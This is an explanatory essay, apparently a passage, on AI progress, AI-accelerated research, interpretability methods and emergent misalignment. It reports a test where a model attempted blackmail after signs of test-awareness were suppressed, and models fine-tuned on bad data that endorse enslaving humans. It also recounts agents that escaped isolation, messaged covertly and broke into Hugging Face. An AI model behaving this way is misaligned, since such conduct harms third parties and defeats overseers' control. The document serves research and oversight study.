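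So a single change of method seems to have nearly doubled the whole industry's rate of progress, although nobody understood the resulting models. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a field can advance only in small steps when its researchers don't understand what they build.

A smooth index can also hide abrupt changes on individual benchmarks. Suppose *α* is 1 and a model's capability rises two units at a time, from four units below a benchmark's difficulty to four above. Its scores will be 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The model goes from almost complete failure to an almost perfect score in four steps, even though its capability rose at a constant rate.

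The index also reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index's units have no natural meaning. *General capability*, a forum post, compares them to IQ points, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

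### Short leads and rising costs

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Another model overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has changed hands 17 times since then. The median stay at the top is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

These figures count models, though, and a company often beats its own record. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, the first five are OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. Two of those four changes of record-holder were from one OpenAI model to another. Still, the gaps between companies seem small. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models, whose makers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were separated by only a few months of progress.

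Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not far behind either. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate. It also puts the gap at 8 index points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at the usual rate. The two figures are consistent if closed models had recently been improving faster than usual. The real gap may be wider, because companies also have unreleased models.

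Fewer organizations can afford to train the leading models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a company that wanted to keep its place for five years would have to increase the computing in its training runs more than a thousandfold. It would also need computing for experiments and other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs took 10 percent. AI companies pay for most of this computing with investors' money, so they have to persuade investors before they can compete.

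An imitator can save on experiments by copying the designs that worked, but it still has to pay for a large training run. These savings probably help explain why open models lag by only a short time. Knowledge of how to build language models has spread widely, but few organizations have the means to build the best ones.

### A few large gains or many small ones

Hanson expected most of the savings in brain emulation to come from many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues examined whether algorithmic progress in language models had followed the same pattern. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

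Researchers trained a small modern language model, then undid particular improvements and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving from all the improvements together was a factor of 7.9.

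The team then compared two basic designs at several sizes. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers published that year, can process a whole passage at once. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 raised the ratio to 352.

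| Change | Saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Rebalancing network size and text, as in the 2022 scaling law | 3.7-fold |
| All the smaller improvements tested or taken from other studies | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The savings multiply, so their shares of the total have to be measured on a logarithmic scale, where the two large changes account for 88 percent.

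The analysis extrapolates a long way from such small networks. Engineers have also spent years learning to tune transformers, and equal effort might have improved the LSTMs. The total is smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and that gap may include better data and many small improvements that nobody has measured. The analysis also leaves out anything after 2023, including reasoning models. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the two large changes still made up most of the gain.

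If this analysis is right, the smooth record of progress is misleading about its causes. The transformer, introduced in 2017, saved more computation each year because computing budgets kept growing, and their steady growth made one idea look like a steady stream of improvements. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one later refinement appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient throughout when compared with transformers that lack the refinement.

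Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year. Their estimate ranges from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, depending on which family of models they use for calibration. They also assume that an improvement helps equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

Savings that grow with scale favor large companies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a small enough training run, algorithmic progress over the whole period might have yielded savings of only a factor of 20. Companies with small budgets may also find it harder to make discoveries, because an idea that works well at large scale can look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment. A good theory of neural networks might let a poorly funded laboratory work out on paper which designs were worth scaling up, but without one, somebody has to pay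 for large experiments to find out. In this case, a lack of understanding seems to concentrate progress in large companies, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

### AI systems in AI research

An AI system can help build its successor even if nobody understands how it works. An AI agent can change a training program, run it, and keep the change if the loss falls, which is how people do much of this work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI differs from most sciences in that researchers optimize their systems directly against the scores they use to judge them, so performance can improve much faster than theory.

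Whether this leads to runaway improvement depends on how strongly a better model helps researchers make the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. Their condition is that a product of three numbers exceeds 1:

*r* · *u* · *c* > 1

The first, *r*, compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The last, *c*, is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms), and it is about 6.5 based on data from past models. The other, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to pass the threshold of 1, which has much the same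 role here as it did for *p* in Shulman's model of emulated researchers.

Nobody has measured *u* properly. Anthropic's staff reported that a model released in April 2026 made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a 16-point rise in the index since early 2025, when it was doubtful that AI helped programmers. This puts *u* at 9 percent per point, which they think is probably too high because people overestimate such gains, though they also think *u* is rising.

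Even below the threshold for an explosion, the loop could more than double the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues don't give this figure, but their equations imply that if the other inputs keep growing steadily, the loop eventually multiplies the growth of capability by 1/(1 − *r* · *u* · *c*), which is about 2.4 with *u* at 9 percent.

The loop might also weaken. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then can't fall much further until somebody improves the other step. AI agents may be best at problems with easily checked answers, such as making a program run faster, and poor at finding new designs. Finding better algorithms may also require experiments that need more computing than anyone can supply.

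Recent evidence from inside a company suggests that the pace really has doubled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had been skeptical of Anthropic's own assessments. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a company report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR's researchers access to internal data and interviews from August to October. METR reported on November 5 that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

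METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. People still directed the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by as much.

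The finding surprised some experts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's recent estimates had been at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

The benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they mostly cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR estimates that the true speedup is between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)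 quotes his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

### Would understanding have made progress less gradual?

If researchers had understood neural networks from the start, progress would have been faster. They might have invented the transformer sooner, balanced network size against the amount of training text correctly in 2020, and avoided many failed experiments. But much of the transformer's advantage appears only at large scale, so they would still have had to wait for chips and money, and the improvement might have been about as smooth.

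The argument from ignorance would be stronger if some designs need far less computing than any in use today, as Yudkowsky believed in 2008. A team with a deep enough theory could then skip years of building larger machines, and the lack of that theory would partly explain why no team has done so. Nobody knows whether such designs exist.

Technologies that engineers understand have often improved gradually too. Chip designers can explain what every part of a processor does, yet processors took decades to reach their present speed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research. Cost and the difficulty of finding new ideas are enough to explain gradual improvement, whether or not engineers understand their products.

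Language-model progress has been widely shared more because companies copy each other's methods than because they don't understand why those methods work. Google published the transformer, and other companies soon had reasoning models after OpenAI released the first. A company that knows what to do can copy a method without knowing why it works, and an explanation would, if anything, make copying easier. OpenAI also led for a year with GPT-4 despite this lack of understanding.

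Anthropic's researchers can learn which changes speed up training without understanding their models, and the company has decided to keep those changes to itself. Sharing could therefore decline while the models remain as hard to understand as they are now.

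## What researchers can read inside a language model

Interpretability researchers can read every weight in a language model without knowing how it produces a translation or a lie. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still calls the interpretation of networks with billions of weights "an unsolved problem". But researchers can now identify some of the concepts a model uses to produce an answer, and can sometimes change the answer by replacing one concept with another.

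*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares the study of neural networks to natural science. A trained network may rely on concepts that no engineer would have thought of, so researchers have to discover them, much as anatomists had to discover what the pancreas does.

### From neurons to features

A single artificial neuron is the obvious thing to examine. A researcher can feed a model thousands of texts, collect the ones that make the neuron respond most strongly, and look for a common theme. Often the texts have none, because the neuron responds to several unrelated things.

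The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents each concept by a pattern across many neurons, which lets it store more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose four neurons represent six concepts, and each concept switches on a different pair. Each neuron then helps represent three concepts, so one neuron isn't enough to tell which concept is present. If only one concept is present, the pair that is on identifies it. If all four neurons are on, at least two concepts are present, but nobody can tell which from the neurons alone. A real network can still work this way because most concepts are absent from most sentences, so such ambiguity is rare.

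A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record its internal state at one layer, which is a long list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder has many more units than the list has numbers. It gives each unit a strength *f*, which can't be negative, and rebuilds the state by adding up fixed patterns *d*, one for each unit:

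*x*(rebuilt) = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

|*x* − *x*(rebuilt)|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first part penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by *λ*, penalizes every active unit, so the autoencoder learns to represent each state with only a few. In the example with four neurons, an ideal autoencoder would learn six units, one for each pair of neurons.

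Researchers call these patterns features. The autoencoder doesn't name them, so a person or another language model has to read the texts in which a feature is strongest and describe what those texts have in common. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that researchers have found concepts inside models that include the length of a line of text, the Golden Gate Bridge and the awareness of being tested.

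The usefulness of features is less clear. Anthropic, where Gurnee's team works, invited outside experts to respond to the paper, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which reported negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025. Nanda calls sparse autoencoders useful but "somewhat limited and flawed". Their training rewards explanations that use few units rather than finding the concepts that matter, so he expects them to capture many unimportant concepts too.

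### Tracing one answer

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point. To study how one state leads to the next, researchers can train a transcoder, which takes the input to part of the network and predicts that part's output. Like the autoencoder, it uses a small number of active features.

An attribution graph uses features to trace one answer to one prompt. A program runs the model on the prompt, lists the active features, and estimates how much each earlier feature *i* contributed to each later feature *j*:

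contribution of *i* to *j* = *f*(*i*) · ∂*f*(*j*)/∂*f*(*i*)

If feature *i* has a strength of 3, and a slight increase in it raises feature *j* by half as much, its contribution to *j* is 1.5. The program draws arrows only for large contributions. The formula is approximate because the network's response is not exactly linear, so researchers check the important arrows by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the later features weaken.

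Nanda describes a well-studied mechanism of the kind such a graph is meant to reveal. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model continues with "basketball". At the word "Jordan", the model combines the current word with the previous one, "Michael", and uses the pair to look up what it has stored about the man, including basketball and Chicago. This happens before the prompt has mentioned sport. At the word "of", later layers retrieve the one fact needed to complete the sentence.

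This is functional understanding, though of a very small part of the model. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict that disrupting the lookup at "Jordan" will spoil the answer even if the processing at "of" is intact. But each graph covers only one prompt, and people give language models an enormous variety of prompts.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can't replace an examination of its workings, though asking for one would be much easier. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who contributed to the commentary, mention a 2025 finding by the same Anthropic group that a model's description of how it added numbers had little to do with how it had reached the sum. People also give sincere but false explanations of their own choices, so the model isn't unusual in this.

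### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a way to read a model's internal state that takes less computation. In a transformer, the state at each word passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers, *W*, turns the state into a score for every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W* to a state from the middle of the network as if it came from the end. It works poorly in earlier layers because those layers represent things differently from the last one.

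The new method, the Jacobian lens, corrects for the difference. The researchers measured how a slight change in the state *h* at layer *ℓ* would alter the final state at the same word and at all later words. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts to get one table of numbers for each layer:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(*ℓ*)

Apart from a rescaling step, the word scores are then *W* · *J*(*ℓ*) · *h*(*ℓ*). The highest-scoring words are those that this state would, on average, make the model likely to output now or later. Averaging matters because a state may favor a word for reasons specific to a single prompt.

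The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They found "spider" high on the list in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

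Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent of the network's layers. If the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", and the researchers had simply swapped the answers, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda found the result convincing overall, though in some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept.

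In another test, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers, matching the order of the calculation.

Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables a model uses and finding its algorithm. Researchers can use the lens to find variables, such as the 21 a model gets when it adds 4 and 17, but the lens doesn't show how the model did the addition. Similarly, a technician might learn which part of the payroll program's memory holds an employee's overtime hours without learning how the program calculates them.

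The researchers also tried to use their theory to change a model's behavior. If a model reasons with words it is ready to say, training it to talk about honesty when interrupted should make it more honest even when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 on written reflections of this kind, then placed it in transcripts where an AI agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the patterns for ethical words that the training had added, the score rose back to 0.22. Nanda liked the experiment but thought several other theories could have inspired it.

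### What the lens misses

The patterns for words make up less than a tenth of the variation in the model's state at any layer. Yet when the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, they could change its answer much more reliably by altering this small part of the state than by altering everything else. However, much of the model's work doesn't depend on these patterns.

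One experiment used passages that didn't mention the language they were written in. For a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
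| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes |

The model evidently writes Spanish using another representation of the language, which the swap doesn't change. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic and compare it to things people do without deliberate attention. They got similar results by suppressing the ten strongest word patterns at every position. With the heaviest suppression, the model got almost no two-step questions right, but it still judged whether a review was positive and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

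The paper's title refers to a theory that people are conscious of a small selection of information, which the brain makes available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. The important point for an auditor is that a model can do a lot without the part the lens reads.

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to single items in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as two separate words. The lens doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless, and the researchers don't know whether this is due to the model or a flaw in the method. They also can't make sense of some readings from later layers.

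### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers rarely know the right answer when they audit a language model, so it is difficult to tell whether an auditing method works. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective that they had chosen, then tested whether teams of auditors could discover it. Companies often train language models with reward models, which are separate networks that score answers. Marks's team trained their model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for advice to drink bottled water, and to satisfy those biases while concealing that it was doing so. Auditors with "white-box" access could examine the model's internals, while those with "black-box" access could study only its behavior. Nanda recalls that the task was difficult and took many researchers a while.

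Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to this model at the start of its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words both when someone asked for a banana bread recipe and when someone asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the planted objective. The logit lens did not show either word, even in the model with the planted objective.

These researchers knew the secret before they looked. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and would have had to guess that they mattered. Nanda was still very impressed, because a surprising word can suggest an explanation that nobody has considered. He had doubts about the artificial model, because training a model to have one peculiar trait may make it represent that subject constantly, while an aim that developed during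 ordinary training might leave fainter traces.

A case without a planted objective also impressed Nanda. An automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. While it was reading the results, words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were high on the list, which suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection. Nanda said he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

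### When a model recognizes a test

The payroll technician could find out what the program would do on a new date by running a copy of it, because the program could not tell a trial from a real payday. Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so a test may not show how they would behave in real use.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues ran six versions of this test 30 times each, and the model never attempted blackmail. Before the model wrote anything, the lens picked up words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers suppressed the patterns for about thirty words connected with tests and pretense, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 percent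 of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs.

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually writing that blackmail is wrong. Nanda also pointed out that the suppression may only make the model less likely to write words like "test". A model reads its own reasoning as it writes, so this could change its later choices even if the lens had not found its real assessment of the situation. Either way, the 180 harmless trials were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the model's belief that it was in a test may have contributed to the result. Interpretability can therefore help researchers check whether a behavioral test was fair.

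Companies also monitor the reasoning that models write down before they answer. Nanda considers this very useful at present, because a model can perform only a limited number of steps before it has to write something, and hard problems need more. The suppression experiments support this, since the model's performance on math problems fell much less when it could write out its steps. But larger models can do more without writing, and he doesn't expect such monitoring to work forever.

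### The dispute over whether networks are understood

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the idea that neural networks are mysterious. They argue that experts know how these networks are structured, because people designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They think claims of ignorance borrow from the old idea that the human mind is beyond understanding, and help sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

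In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) writes that "we barely have any scientific understanding" of what AI systems can do or how they fail. He finds this alarming and wants physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers to develop a science of intelligence together.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Guest and colleagues describe component understanding and knowledge of the system's purpose, while Ganguli complains about a lack of functional understanding. The word "function" causes some of the confusion, because it can mean what a system is for or how its parts produce what it does. Between them, the payroll clerks and the technician knew their program's purpose and every instruction in it, but they couldn't explain the overtime calculation.

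*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) quotes a definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. Engineers know a network's parts and what each does. They know its organization only partly, because they know which neuron feeds which but mostly don't know which group of neurons does a particular job, such as looking up facts about Michael Jordan. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of trying to settle questions about how a model works by saying that it multiplies matrices or predicts the next word. Both descriptions are true of every language model, so they can't explain why one model blackmails an executive and another doesn't.

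Knowing a network's target function isn't enough to understand the network, because the function specifies only what the network should do. Ganguli gives the example of image recognition. Engineers know that a network should label cats as cats, but someone can completely fool it by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

Guest and colleagues say that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways that people can't predict or control, and that experts understand them nonetheless. This is true of pendulums. A physicist can't say where a chaotic pendulum will be in five minutes, but she can calculate a height it will never exceed, because its energy is limited. Nobody can derive a comparable limit from a language model's weights, such as that it will never blackmail anyone. An expert may understand a system well without predicting every detail of its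 behavior, but to assure others that it is safe, she has to be able to rule some behaviors out.

Guest and colleagues are right that ignorance of how a network works is not evidence that it has extraordinary powers. But their charge of mysticism doesn't fit Ganguli, who expects science to explain these systems and describes some progress. One puzzle was why training doesn't get stuck in a poor solution where every small change to the weights increases the error. In a network with billions of weights, the error nearly always falls in some direction. If it were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, the chance of it rising in all of them would be about one in a million with 20 weights, and would halve with every weight added. This helps to explain why training works in general, but not what a particular network has learned.

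### What an inspection can promise

Auditors can sometimes use current tools to show that a concept is active inside a model and, by swapping or suppressing it, that it affects a particular answer. Showing that something is absent is much harder. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with their lens is enough, because training might turn a harmful habit into automatic processing that the lens can't detect. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that basically no existing interpretability method is reliably helpful in every investigation.

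Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to pick out transcripts for people to review, since it takes little compute to run. Nobody has measured how accurate it would be, but a hypothetical example shows why accuracy matters. If one transcript in 10,000 contained harmful scheming, a monitor that flagged 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the harmless ones would flag about 10,100 transcripts out of a million, of which 90 would be harmful. Reviewers might find that worthwhile, because they would have to read only about one percent of the total. Ten harmful transcripts would remain unidentified among the 990,000 or so that the monitor had passed.

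## Emergent misalignment and the July 2026 agent break-in

In two recent cases, language models did harm that their developers had not expected. In a 2025 experiment, training models on faulty computer code made them give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Someone who accepts inference (b) would blame both on opacity, since nobody could know in advance what these systems would do in new conditions. But opacity may not be the only cause, because software that people understand also has security holes, and people ignore alarms about it too.

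### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished language models, which means they trained them further on a small, specialized set of examples. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the set used for GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct had 6,000 examples of code, all with security flaws not disclosed to the user.

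The researchers then asked the models about other things. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) opens with a model offering "Humans should be enslaved by AI" as a philosophical thought. When asked how to make money quickly, a model recommended robbing people who were alone and distracted. About one in five answers to open-ended questions were like this. The model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, so it had not simply become willing to obey any harmful request. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

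The researchers also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes. Models trained on secure code did not become malicious, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. Apparently, the flawed code was not enough by itself to make a model malicious, and it mattered whether the programmer was deceiving someone.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the models in the second control, which were trained on the educational examples, still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. When researchers told these models "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small share of their answers were also malicious. The educational framing seems to have tied the bad behavior to a particular context without removing it.

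Other teams have reproduced the effect with different data, and the rate varies with the model, the training set and how researchers grade the answers. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reported rates of 27 to 35 percent on 168 prompts about other subjects for three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) calls the effect "a surprising phenomenon". It explains that people would describe the training task as producing insecure code and the result as being generally evil, which are different concepts. People can call a result surprising without having tried to forecast it, so this is weak evidence that experts would have guessed wrong. But it does show that people who could accurately describe every training example still had no description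 of what the model would learn from them.

### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the effect was specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money. Training on subtly incorrect answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously incorrect ones.

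The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, giving them only a score that rewarded wrong answers. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, they suspected that the models already had some representation of a misaligned character, which training only had to strengthen. Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" persona.

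To find that representation, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They then tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's pattern *d* to the model's internal state *x*:

*x*(steered) = *x* + *s* · *d*

A positive *s* pushes the model toward the feature and a negative *s* pushes it away. The team kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest one "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

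This suggests an explanation. GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens whatever makes such code more likely, including the tendency to imitate villains. That tendency also affects the model's answers about money and who should rule the world.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

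The explanation has also helped researchers detect misalignment. Among the models that Wang and colleagues compared, the toxic persona feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones without error. In another experiment, they mixed correct and incorrect training data. Behavioral tests detected misalignment only when about 25 percent of the health advice, or 75 percent of the code, was incorrect, but the feature was already noticeably stronger when only 5 percent of the data was incorrect.

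Wang and colleagues admit that this was an easy case. They knew what misbehavior to look for, they could provoke it at will, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They also could not fully explain how the ten features combine to produce a particular model's behavior.

*Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of research, offers evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't require malicious data. Graders judged 5.9 percent of coherent answers misaligned after models were fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 percent after fine-tuning on harmless scatological ones. Another team had measured 4 percent after training on explicitly misaligned code. So villains may not fully explain the misalignment, or the graders may be counting some answers that are merely odd. But these rates are far below those in the October 2026 study, and I doubt that odd preferences explain results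 that large.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could have fitted the training examples just as well by writing insecure code and behaving normally otherwise. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that describes broad misalignment as an easily reached solution. The paper suggests that it is easy to reach because the network already has the directions that represent personas, and fine-tuning uses them.

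A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose that a model's tendency to do harm depends on two weights. One, *p*, controls a persona that the model already has, and the other, *q*, controls a new habit limited to code:

harm in code = 3*p* + *q*,  harm elsewhere = 3*p*

The training examples contain only code, so they reward harm in code and neither reward nor penalize harm elsewhere. Harm in code responds three times as strongly to *p* as to *q*, so gradient descent moves *p* three times as far. When *q* has risen by 1, *p* has risen by 3, which raises harm in code by 10 and harm elsewhere by 9.

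An obvious remedy is to add ordinary, harmless conversations to the training data, so that misbehaving in them increases the error, but models can still learn to be malicious in contexts that standard tests don't cover. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports this result for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Models trained on the mixture looked aligned in standard tests, but the misaligned answers returned when the researchers added a prompt about coding. These answers were more frequent when the mixture had contained more insecure code.

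### A quick but partial repair

After fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, Wang and colleagues also trained it a little more on good examples. Between 120 and 200 examples of secure code (their paper gives both figures) removed nearly all the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. In both cases, the good examples amounted to only 2 or 3 percent of the data that had caused the problem.

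Retraining may have only suppressed the misbehavior, since the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and some kinds of misbehavior hadn't returned to their original levels by the end. The results from mixed training data are another reason not to trust a clean score on a standard test.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment unexpectedly, and within a few months they had partly explained it and partly repaired it. The repair depended little on the explanation, since anyone might think of giving a badly trained model some good examples. Only steering the model away from the toxic persona required knowing that the model had a feature for it.

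### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known flaws in software. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' full ability. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. They then found a way through that service to the internet, where they collected login credentials that people had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took private data and code.

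Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on July 20.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. It had invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

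### Why the agents attacked

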